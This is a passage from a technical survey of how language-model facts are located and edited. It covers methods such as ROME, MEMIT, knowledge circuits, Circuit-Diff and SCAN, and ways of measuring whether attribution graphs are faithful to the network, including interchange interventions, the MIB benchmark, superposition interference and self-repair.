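Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Every layer adds to the same running sum. If layers 4, 5 and 6 each add 2 points to the score for "Paris", an edit at layer 12 that adds 9 points to "Lyon" changes the answer, even though the earlier layers still add their 6 points to "Paris".

Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact. If so, tracing shows which layers training happened to use, and an editor can use others. Hase and colleagues find this plausible but puzzling, since later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. Overriding remains a hypothesis, and the two papers draw opposite lessons from research by Zhao and colleagues. Meng and colleagues cite it for the finding that reordering a transformer's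 layers changes little, while Hase and colleagues cite it for the finding that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

Their broader reply is that locating a fact and overwriting it are different tasks. Tracing is used to find which activations carry the fact during a run, whereas editing requires knowing where a change in weights would best alter the answer. A correct tracing result can therefore be useless for editing. Tracing did help with the choice of token, by drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues point out that here too, a fact-by-fact test would give stronger evidence.

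Researchers have continued to choose layers by tracing. For example, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) studied editing in a toy transformer with two layers, traced facts, found a stronger effect in the first MLP layer, and edited that layer. The result of Hase and colleagues suggests the simpler check of trying the edit at each layer on a sample of facts and keeping the layer that works best.

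Location may still matter for removing a fact. In the example with "Lyon", anything that weakened the addition at layer 12 could bring "Paris" back. The erasure test above wouldn't detect this, because it measured only how far the probability of the old answer fell. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) proposes confining changes to the components that look a fact up, to make both unlearning and editing more robust. This is a different use of location from choosing the layer where a new answer is easiest to insert.

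### Circuits before and after an edit

Causal tracing gives each layer a score but doesn't show how the parts work together. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, drew a graph of the whole route from subject to answer. Its nodes are the input, the attention heads (the separate units within attention), the MLP layers and the output, and at first nearly every pair is connected. To decide whether to keep an edge e, they set what passes along it to zero and compute

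S(e) = log P(answer) − log P(answer without e).

If the loss is below a threshold, they delete the edge and go on to the next. The edges that remain form a "knowledge circuit".

Researchers built circuits in GPT-2 medium for 14 kinds of knowledge, such as the language of a country, and ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed. With less than 10% of the original graph, the circuits placed the right answer among the top ten tokens for 73% of the facts used to build them, compared with 98% for the full model. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on new facts. Results varied widely, and the circuit for the colour of a fruit's flesh kept only 20% of the answers it was built on.

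The circuit scored 75% on new facts about national languages, while the full model scored 16%. Yao and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network add noise that hides the knowledge. They may be right, but a circuit that correctly answers questions the full model gets wrong does not exactly describe how the full model works.

Researchers have used circuits to compare editing methods. After a ROME edit, the new information entered mainly at the edited layer, and "mover heads" in later layers carried it to the last token. After fine-tuning, the new answer appeared more directly and dominated the later computation. This comparison shows how edits take effect but doesn't make them more accurate. According to *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), a later method called CaKE uses circuits to edit, by guiding the model to activate the changed knowledge and form new reasoning pathways with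 it.

### Using an edit to find the features

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, reverse the usual order by editing a fact first and then looking for the features that changed. They published the method in September 2026 and tested it on Gemma-2-2B:

1. Draw the attribution graph for a prompt, for example one that asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in.
2. Use MEMIT to change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome".
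3. Draw the graph for the same prompt in the edited model, with the same cross-layer transcoder.
4. Compare each feature's activation in the two graphs, and its influence on "Paris" in the old graph with its influence on "Rome" in the new one.

For a feature at one token position, the change in activation is

δ = (a_after − a_before) / max(a_after, a_before).

A feature that was inactive before the edit and active after it has δ = 1 and counts as "appeared". One that switched off has δ = −1 and counts as "disappeared". Friedman and Song rank the features by the size of δ multiplied by the size of the change in influence.

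Across 500 CounterFact edits, 94.4% of the features in the edited model's graphs had appeared after the edit, and 27.2% of those in the original graphs had disappeared. These were too many features to locate the change, so Friedman and Song measured how much activations shift when the fact in question has not changed. For each edit, they used prompts about other subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris, and kept only features whose shifts were larger than 99% of those on these prompts. This left 14.0% of the features on the "appeared" side and 3.2% on the "disappeared" side.

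#### Patching the selected features

Friedman and Song then tested whether the selected features matter in the unedited model. They turned on features that had appeared, to see whether the score for the new answer rose, and suppressed features that had disappeared, to see whether the score for the old answer fell. For comparison, they repeated the test with equally many of the features that had the most influence in the graph. The table gives the results for the top 5% of features in each ranking, over 24 edits. Each score is the network's raw score for the answer, relative to the average over all tokens.

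| Test | Features ranked by Circuit-Diff | Features ranked by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, all features | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, after the filter | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, all features | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, after the filter | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Circuit-Diff was better than the influence ranking at finding features that promote the new answer. For features that support the old answer, it did no better, and after the filter it did worse. The influence ranking uses only the original model's graph, so an ordinary attribution graph can show which features support a model's present answer without any edit. The features chosen by either method had a larger effect than random features.

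The absolute effect sizes are optimistic because the researchers used the strength and range of layers that worked best for each set. Single features had little effect, and the influence ranking usually did better in those tests. Ranking features only by how much their outgoing edges had changed worked no better than chance, so the useful information was in the features and their influence.

#### From Paris to Rome

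In the Eiffel Tower example, the features that disappeared include one that responds to "Louvre Museum in Paris" and another for the French Revolution. The new ones include features for "in Rome, Italy", for Caesar and legions, and for rival popes. So the edit affected features for ideas associated with the two cities as well as for their names. This doesn't show that the model would reason correctly about a tower in Rome, which is what the RippleEdits questions test.

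The positions of these features fit the difference between locating a fact and overwriting it. Many new features appeared at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, within the range that MEMIT had edited. The features for Paris disappeared mainly in layers 15 to 25 at the end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. Such a comparison shows where an edit entered and what it affected later, but the model need not have stored the original fact in the layers in between. One feature with no clear meaning was near the top of the list in 12 of 25 edits, and Friedman and Song suspect that it responds to editing itself.

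The method also depends on a transcoder that was trained on the unedited model. The researchers measured how much of the path from prompt to answer runs through features instead of error nodes. In 20 trials, this score fell by about 0.3 on the edited fact but hardly changed on facts about other subjects, so the transcoder became less reliable on the fact they needed it for. Further training on the edited model recovered little of the loss. The score fell further with ten edits in one model, so they edited one fact at a time.

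Friedman and Song did not use the features they found to make a better edit. Their graphs help to examine what MEMIT has done.

### Editing through the located features

*SCAN* (March 2026) uses an attribution graph to make the edit. The researchers draw the graph for the answer they want to replace, prune it, and select the features active at the last token of the subject. They then adjust these features' decoder vectors, which the features add to the network, through training until the model gives the new answer.

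The decoder vectors belong to the transcoder, so the language model's own weights never change. If feature u has activation z_u, and training has changed its decoder vector from d_u to d̂_u, the program adds

Δh = Σ z_u (d̂_u − d_u)

to the model's activations, with the sum running over the selected features. This is only the difference that the edit makes, so the transcoder's errors in imitating the original MLP layer don't enter the model.

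The transcoder has to stay alongside the model for as long as the edit is meant to last. So does the program that draws the graphs, because it must decide for every new prompt whether an edit applies. It selects features from the new prompt's graph and compares them with the set V_A stored for each edit:

overlap = |V_A ∩ V_B| / |V_A ∪ V_B|,

where V_B is the set from the new prompt. If the overlap exceeds 0.25, the program applies the edit. Suppose an edit has 10 stored features. A rewording with 8 features, 6 of them shared, has an overlap of 6/12 = 0.5 and triggers the edit. An unrelated prompt with 8 features and 2 shared ones has an overlap of 2/16, or about 0.13, and does not.

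The language model by itself would still give the old answer, and a graph read from its own weights would still show the old fact. In this respect SCAN resembles an external database more than a permanent edit.

#### Scores after 1,000 edits

The researchers made 1,000 successive edits to each of three models and compared SCAN with six other editors. Fine-tuning, RECT, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the model's weights. GRACE and MELO leave the weights unchanged and, like SCAN, store edits separately and apply an edit when it seems relevant to the prompt. The table gives percentages for efficacy, generalisation and locality, in that order, for Qwen3-8B.

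| Editor | CounterFact | ZsRE | WikiFactDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 6.2 / 3.1 / 5.1 | 20.7 / 20.2 / 18.5 | 26.1 / 25.1 / 26.6 |
| RECT | 42.6 / 27.8 / 2.8 | 30.4 / 28.8 / 11.2 | 12.0 / 10.0 / 0.8 |
| MEMIT | 9.3 / 5.4 / 0.1 | 36.5 / 32.2 / 20.4 | 1.2 / 0.7 / 6.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 91.9 / 25.9 / 74.5 | 96.8 / 77.4 / 87.5 | 70.4 / 60.9 / 68.5 |
| GRACE | 100 / 0.7 / 100 | 100 / 27.4 / 100 | 99.9 / 46.1 / 98.8 |
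| MELO | 88.0 / 32.5 / 64.6 | 79.1 / 66.7 / 99.5 | 72.4 / 61.0 / 97.1 |
| SCAN | 100 / 98.3 / 93.0 | 100 / 95.4 / 100 | 100 / 89.3 / 90.3 |

The pattern was similar for the other two models. The next table compares SCAN with the best of the other editors by the harmonic mean of the three criteria, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Model | CounterFact | ZsRE | WikiFactDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
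| Gemma2-2B | 93.5 (MELO 50.0) | 99.3 (MELO 69.4) | 94.4 (MELO 79.4) |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.0 (MELO 50.9) | 98.4 (AlphaEdit 87.0) | 93.0 (MELO 75.3) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 93.6 (MELO 63.7) | 96.8 (AlphaEdit 84.9) | 92.1 (MELO 83.1) |

AlphaEdit's scores on rewordings are much lower here than Fang and colleagues reported. Part of the reason must be that an edit counts here only if the new answer is the model's top choice, whereas Fang and colleagues counted an edit if the new answer was more probable than the old one.

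SCAN also kept the models' scores on six general tests roughly level through 3,000 edits, while the scores of models edited with MEMIT and RECT collapsed. This is less surprising given that SCAN doesn't alter the model's weights. Edits therefore cannot build up damage in them, and a prompt that triggers no edit gets the original model's answer.

#### How much does the graph contribute?

GRACE and MELO are the fairest comparison for the same reason. GRACE matched SCAN on efficacy and had slightly better locality on CounterFact, but its edits applied to almost no reworded prompts. GRACE tests whether an edit applies by measuring the distance between activations, while SCAN compares features. SCAN's main advantage over GRACE is therefore in detecting when a prompt concerns an edited fact.

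*SCAN* tested this recognition separately on 1,000 CounterFact cases with Qwen3-8B. Across all features in the pruned graphs, a prompt overlapped less with its own rewording (0.26 on average) than with a prompt about a different subject (0.30). The graphs contained many general features, such as one that promotes the names of languages and is active in any question about a mother tongue. With only the features at the subject's last token, the overlap rose to 0.59 for rewordings and fell to 0.16 for other subjects. The 0.25 threshold then correctly classified 99% of the rewordings and 93% of the other prompts.

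So the choice of token made a large difference. It is unknown whether the attribution graph also did, because every version in this test started from one. A control could keep the transcoder and the threshold but select the most active features at the subject's last token, without computing how they influence the answer. If that version scored as well, the transcoder's features and the choice of token would explain the result, and the program would not need to build a graph for every prompt.

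Features at the subject's last token, like ROME's key, may identify the subject better than they identify the fact. Editing a person's mother tongue could then also affect the model's answers about that person's birthplace, and CounterFact's locality prompts don't test for this.

SCAN is thus the only one of these methods that combines a located graph with clearly better edits, but it does not measure how much of the improvement comes from the graph. Hase and colleagues compared edits at the layers that tracing favoured with edits elsewhere, and found almost no benefit from location. Knowledge circuits and Circuit-Diff have mostly been used to describe edits made by other methods. A stronger case for locating facts would need a comparison like Hase and colleagues', but between features instead of layers. It would apply the same editor to features the graph ranks highly and to equally active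 features it ranks low.

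## How is a graph's faithfulness to the network measured?

Researchers have four main ways to test whether a graph describes the computation a network really performs. In rough order of strength, they are:

1. Reconstruction error: how closely the parts behind the graph reproduce the network's activations.
2. Agreement of outputs: how often a model built from the graph gives the same answers as the network.
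3. Agreement under intervention: whether changing a node in the graph has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.
4. The round-trip condition: whether a graph drawn from the edited network matches the edited graph, with the network's behaviour changed only where the edit calls for it.

Several kinds of graph do well on the first two tests, and some do moderately well on the third. None of the studies described so far ran the fourth in full. A good result on the third test is only limited evidence of faithfulness, because conflicting graphs of the same network can all pass it.

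### Reconstruction error

A transcoder's features should reproduce the output of an MLP layer. If y is the true output at one token position, ŷ is the transcoder's estimate and ȳ is the average output, a common measure of the error is

E = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²,

with both sums running over many tokens. E is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a transcoder that always returns the average. Some researchers report 1 − E instead, which they call the explained variance.

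Ameisen and colleagues measured a normalised error of about 11.5% for their largest transcoder on an 18-layer research model, and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Draye and colleagues report an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, or an error of 20% to 30%. The two teams may have normalised their errors differently, so small differences between these figures mean little.

A transcoder with a low error can still change the network's answer. Suppose that the average output is zero, the layer's true output is (3, 4) and the estimate is (3, 3). Then E is 1/25, or 4%. But if later layers use only the second number, and produce "Paris" when it is above 3.5 and "Lyon" otherwise, the estimate changes the answer from "Paris" to "Lyon". A much larger error in the first number, which later layers ignore, would not affect the answer.

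### Agreement of outputs

The direct check is to run the substitute model and compare its predictions with the network's. For the 18-layer model, the two predicted the same next token about half the time. This was a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

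The same check is useless for an attribution graph of a single prompt, because error nodes force the outputs to match. Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the graph depends on those error nodes, using two scores:

- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that traces all the way back to the tokens of the prompt. The rest traces back to error nodes.
- The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It is the share of a node's input that does not come directly from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight for those that influence the answer more.

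Suppose a graph is a single chain from a token through two features to the answer, and error nodes supply a tenth of the input at each of the three steps. Its completeness is 0.90, but its replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, because errors compound along the chain.

For one prompt, a graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Single-layer transcoders gave almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Path length probably explains part of the gap, because errors can enter at more points along a longer path. On another prompt, the average path from token to answer had 3.7 steps with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, but for different models and prompts.

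Pruning a graph to make it readable lowers these scores if the removed nodes count as errors. The graph for one acronym prompt had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting), and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

Neither score measures whether the graph's mechanism matches the network's. Even a graph with no error nodes could produce the same answer as the network through a different mechanism.

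### Agreement under intervention

Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and others developed, gives a precise test for this. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use it to compare a network N with a small algorithm H, whose named variables can serve as the nodes of a graph. A researcher pairs a variable X with a set of features Π in the network. An interchange intervention then uses two inputs, a base b and a counterfactual c:

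- In the algorithm, run b, but give X the value it has for c.
- In the network, run b, but give the features Π the values they have for c.

The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the two outputs match:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ [H(b; X from c) = N(b; Π from c)],

where D is the set of pairs (b, c) and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

For example, an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers might have a variable for whether a one is carried. The base input is 17 + 25, which carries a one, and the counterfactual input is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Setting the variable to its counterfactual value changes the algorithm's answer to the base input from 42 to 32. If the same swap on the corresponding features in the network also produces 32, that is evidence that those features represent the carry.

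This test can expose a graph that gives all the right answers. Suppose a graph goes from a city to its state and from the state to its capital, but the network has simply memorised a capital for each city. The network also has a feature for the state, which no later layer uses. The graph and the network agree on every prompt, and the state feature may even be perfectly reconstructed. Swapping the state shows the difference:

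| City in the prompt | State taken from | Graph's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Dallas | Austin | Austin |
| Dallas | Oakland | Sacramento | Austin |
| Oakland | Oakland | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Oakland | Dallas | Austin | Sacramento |

The IIA is 2/4, or 50%, and both matches come from pairs in which the swap changed nothing. Adding more such pairs would raise the score without making the graph more faithful.

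Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced Texas features with California features, and the model's answer changed as the two-step graph implies. Feature experiments like this one often push activations well outside their normal range, whereas an interchange intervention uses only values that the network produces for some real input.

Ameisen and colleagues also took pairs of features and compared the first feature's influence on the second in the graph with the real effect of switching the first one off. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when both sets of values have the same order, was 0.72. The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which effects are larger, though this correlation doesn't test their exact size.

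Another experiment made the same change in the original model and in the substitute model corrected for the prompt. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over further layers, gradually in direction but sometimes severely in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the substitute's fixed normalisation is the cause.

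Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error, but in this experiment their predictions of direction were slightly worse, if anything, and their errors in size were larger. Better results on the first test therefore don't guarantee better results on the third. Friedman and Song also cite 2026 work in which Lange and colleagues question the faithfulness of cross-layer transcoders on toy models whose true mechanism is known.

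### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Papers often test their graphs in their own way, which makes the results hard to compare. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, MIB, fixes the tasks, models and measures. One part of it tests circuits, meaning subsets of the network's own nodes and edges. Everything outside the circuit receives the activations it would have on a second prompt with a different answer, and the score is

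f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the second prompt's answer. C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the full network, −4 with every component replaced, and 2 for the circuit, then f is 6/8, or 0.75.

Larger circuits usually do better, so the benchmark computes f for a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The main measure of faithfulness is the area between f and 1:

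CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

where C_k is a circuit with a share k of the edges. A CMD of 0 means that circuits of every size match the full network. The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B. The last two columns use gradients to estimate which edges or nodes affect the answer most.

| Task | Random edges | Selected edges | Selected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing "John gave an apple to" with the right name | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
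| Addition and subtraction | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Easier school science questions | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Harder school science questions | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Graphs of selected edges matched the network closely on the two simplest tasks and less closely on the science questions. Selecting whole nodes worked much worse, probably because each node brings all its outgoing edges into the circuit.

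The benchmark also reports the area under f, which is 1 if every circuit matches the network exactly. One method scored 3.20 on the task about names with Gemma-2-2B, because its circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did. The measure helps find components that support an answer, but a score so far above 1 is not a sign of faithfulness.

To test whether the methods find the right edges, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to use a circuit they had chosen in advance. They measured how reliably each method ranked that circuit's edges above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.81, and the edge-selection method in the table scored 0.71. Measuring the exact effect of each edge separately scored only 0.28. This method is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain the poor result. The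 method can also miss edges that matter only in combination.

#### Finding a variable inside the network

The benchmark's other part measures IIA. The best of its original methods, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains directions in activation space so that swapping the activations along them changes the output as the algorithm predicts. On multiple-choice questions, DAS found directions in Gemma-2-2B for the position of the right answer, with an IIA of 93% in the best layer and 77% on average.

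The variable for the carried 1 was much harder to find. No original method scored above 44% on Gemma-2-2B, which Mueller and colleagues consider no better than chance, or above 65% on Llama-3.1 8B. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form these methods cannot detect.

Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw numbers in the activation vector. For a city's continent in Gemma-2-2B, the average IIA was 64% with features, 66% with raw numbers and 75% with DAS. The test didn't include transcoder features, but it is a reason not to assume that a readable feature is the best place to intervene.

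The benchmark runs these IIA tests only on prompts that the network answers correctly. The results therefore provide little evidence about the network's mistakes, where the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted were least faithful.

#### Results from the shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of a competition built on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and no method was best on every measure. One team discarded edges whose estimated effect was positive on some samples of the training data and negative on others. Compared with the edge-selection method in the table, this lowered CMD from 0.03 to 0.02 for GPT-2 on the task about names, but raised it from 0.14 to 0.45 for Llama-3.1 8B on the colour questions.

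Another team extended DAS with nonlinear functions. This raised the best-layer IIA for a city's country in Llama-3.1 8B from 64% to 79%, but the best-layer IIA for the carried 1 stayed at 65%.

### Several graphs can fit the same network

Many different graphs may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

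Their argument has three steps:

1. Fix the behaviour to explain and the standard an explanation must meet, such as giving the right answer on every input.
2. Count two explanations as conflicting if they propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.
3. List the candidates and count how many meet the standard. If conflicting ones do, meeting it cannot show which one is right.

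Eighty-five circuits in the network each computed XOR perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in about 536 ways. Starting instead from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that matched them gave 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Such ambiguity can arise in a single neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is the average of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.25 as "true", and AND if we raise the cutoff to 0.75. Either label is correct, provided the labels on later neurons are consistent with it.

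Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

#### Does it matter which graph is right?

Some philosophers of science would reply that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about DAS. Makelov and colleagues (2023) objected that DAS interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. Wu and colleagues (2024) answered that the results still let people predict and control the network.

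This reply is only partly reassuring for someone editing a network. If two circuits can each produce an answer alone, deleting an edge from one may leave the answer unchanged because the other still works. A test that runs each circuit separately would miss this. The graph has to predict what happens when the rest of the network is present, and checking that requires interventions on the full network.

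Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. It didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and one extra node is a weak reason to reject an explanation. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test.

A further objection is that toy networks have spare capacity that large models may not. In support of this, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, though only up to four. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

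### When the mapping does the work

IIA depends on a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If that mapping is allowed to be arbitrarily complicated, a perfect score can be meaningless. According to Arad and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that flexible nonlinear mappings can find almost any variable, even one the network doesn't have.

This can happen in the network that memorised a capital for each city. Let h_D and h_O be its activation vectors for Dallas and Oakland at some layer.

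1. The test first applies an invertible function F to the activations, so that one coordinate stands for the state. We can define F(h_D) = (Texas, Dallas) and F(h_O) = (California, Oakland).
2. Putting Oakland's state into the Dallas run gives (California, Dallas), a combination that neither prompt produces.
3. The inverse of F has to turn this pair back into an activation vector. Since F can be any invertible function, we can choose a vector close to h_O, from which the network answers "Sacramento".
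4. We do the same for (Texas, Oakland), choosing a vector from which the network answers "Austin".

All four swaps in the earlier table now match, so the IIA rises from 50% to 100%. The network hasn't changed and still doesn't use the state. We built the link between cities and states into F. The same construction works for other algorithms that give the right answers, as long as the activations at that layer differ between inputs and the network can produce every answer the swaps require.

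The obvious response is to restrict F. The original version of DAS allows only rotations, so a variable has to correspond to directions in activation space. This rules out the construction above, but could also rule out variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Mueller and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for their weak results on the carried-one variable.

Testing on new inputs also helps, because a mapping that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. But it doesn't detect a mapping that has learned to compute the variable itself. Arad and colleagues compare this to an older problem with probing classifiers, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. These classifiers could memorise the answers themselves. Arad and colleagues call for more controls. One option would be to train the same kind of mapping on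 a network with random weights, where a high score would have to come from the mapping.

In the shared task, the simpler of the two new mappings did about as well as the more flexible one, so it was enough to get most of the improvement over DAS. But this doesn't show that either mapping found a variable the network uses.

### Which graphs have passed which tests?

The table covers the main kinds of graph described so far. "None reported" means that the studies of that graph gave no such result.

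| Graph | Reconstruction | Outputs | Interventions | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules extracted from trained networks | None reported | 99% agreement on training examples, but 10% where the network was wrong | None reported | None reported |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Exact, because the edges are the weights | Circuits keep up performance on their tasks | Causal scrubbing passed on some tasks | Trivial for unlabelled edges; none reported for labels |
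| Parameter components | Exact when the remainder is included | Tested with unneeded components removed | One edit by hand | None reported |
| Concept graphs (HNI) | None reported | A chart without an overall rate | Patch swaps on 119 images | None reported |
| Labelled weights (*LARQL*) | Weights copied, apart from rounding | No systematic comparison of listed facts with answers | A few demonstrations | Separate parts of the test, on different edits |
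| Attribution graphs | Error of roughly 10% to 30% | Same next token about half the time in one model | Rank correlation of 0.72 between features | Redrawn only after an edit made without the graph |
| Knowledge circuits | Not needed, because the nodes are the network's own parts | 73% of known facts recovered, against 98% for the full model | Edges removed one at a time to find the circuit | Redrawn only after an edit made without the graph |

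Several studies ran part of the fourth test. Divinci AI queried its index again after a deletion but didn't report the edited model's answer. *LARQL* reported its edited model's answer in the Atlantis demonstration, but didn't report a graph rebuilt from the edited weights. Xiong and colleagues measured a deleted concept again, but only on examples that the edit had corrected.

Yao et al. and Friedman & Song each drew new graphs after ROME or MEMIT had changed a fact, so neither had an edited graph to compare with the new ones.

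Friedman and Song's experiments also show why this test is difficult for feature graphs. Their transcoder was trained on the unedited model, so the replacement score on an edited fact typically fell by about 0.3, though completeness fell by only about 0.06. The replacement score was 0.47 after a single edit and 0.36 with ten edits in one model. Part of any difference between the two graphs may therefore come from the transcoder's poorer fit to the edited model.

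Training a new transcoder on the edited model would avoid the poor fit, but its features would not correspond one to one with the old ones, so researchers would need a way to match them. They would also need to know how much two graphs of the same unedited network differ when they come from separately trained transcoders, because only larger differences could be attributed to the edit.

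## Why is a faithful mapping hard to obtain?

Trained networks store many facts in overlapping directions, often compensate for removed parts, and route information differently from prompt to prompt. The tools that draw graphs also leave part of the computation unexplained and may mislabel the rest. Researchers have a partial remedy for each of these obstacles, but a remedy for one sometimes makes another worse.

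### Overlapping facts

In the linear memory with two capitals, we could edit one capital without changing the other because the keys were at right angles. In the example for ROME, the keys for France and Italy had a dot product of 0.6, so a simple edit to France's capital leaked 60% of the change into Italy's answer. For unit keys, the share that leaks equals the dot product.

With such keys, simply adding up the stored pairs fails even before an edit. If Paris, Rome and Lyon are again (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the memory returns Paris plus 0.6 times Rome for France. That is (1, 0.6), which is closer to Lyon than to Paris. Even in a matrix that returns both capitals exactly, changing France's capital to Lyon also changes Italy's answer from (0, 1) to (0, 1.6). The nearest city is still Rome, so a locality test that checks only the top answer would miss this change.

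ROME's correction for overlap removes this leak, but the change to the weights is larger. It needs a row of numbers that gives 1 for France's key and 0 for Italy's. If c is the overlap between two unit keys, the shortest such row has length

1 / √(1 − c²).

That is 1.25 for an overlap of 0.6, 3.2 for 0.95 and 7.1 for 0.99. The more alike two facts are, the more a clean edit to one disturbs inputs that match neither.

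Once facts outnumber dimensions, no correction can remove every leak. For N unit keys in d dimensions, the squared overlaps of a key with all the others add up to at least N/d − 1 on average. With a million keys in 10,000 dimensions (about the number of neurons in one layer of the Gemma 3 model that *LARQL* indexes), the total is at least 99, which corresponds to a typical overlap of about 0.01. A single 1% leak is harmless, but if 10,000 simple edits leaked with random signs, the disturbance to a typical fact would reach √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, as large as an edit itself. If the leaks all had the same sign, 100 edits would cause the same disturbance.

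*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives a similar linear growth in interference for successive edits to language models. The interference is zero only if the stored representations are orthogonal. Otherwise, it accumulates until the model loses both the original and the edited facts. AlphaEdit avoids some of this interference, but only while unused directions remain.

Using features instead of neurons as the graph's nodes doesn't remove the overlap either. If a transcoder has 32 features for every dimension, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 31 on average. This does little harm in an ordinary run because only a few features are active at once. But a change to the weights applies to every input, including those that activate the overlapping features.

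### Compensation after a deletion

Deleting an edge removes one route to an answer, but other parts of the network may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on an unrelated prompt, then compared the drop in the top answer's score with the amount the layer had directly added to it. For the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss, so a layer that directly added 10 points would appear to add only 3.

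A later attention layer compensated by contributing more, which is the Hydra effect in the strict sense. In one example, layer 20 became more important after the researchers removed layer 18's contribution. Late MLP layers, which often suppress the top answer, also compensated by suppressing it less. Both changes happen within a single run, without any change to the weights, so a permanent deletion could trigger them every time someone uses the model.

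*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation when single attention heads were removed, on ordinary text and in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

Part of it needs no backup component at all. Before scoring the possible next tokens, the network divides the residual stream by its size, S. Removing a head often shrinks the stream to a smaller size, S′, so everything that remains counts for more:

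change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · change in the head's contribution.

Suppose the right token has a score of 20, the removed head had added 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The score then changes by 0.4 − 0.51 = −0.11, so the head seems to matter only about a fifth as much as the 0.5 it had added. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair of direct effects to this rescaling.

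#### Finding the backups

The clearest example of backup components is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", and three attention heads contribute much of the signal for that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's margin for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. A graph can therefore describe the intact model correctly and still lead to a wrong prediction about the effect of removing those heads.

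Their remedy is to measure every remaining head twice:

growth(u) = effect of removing u after the deletion − effect of removing u before it.

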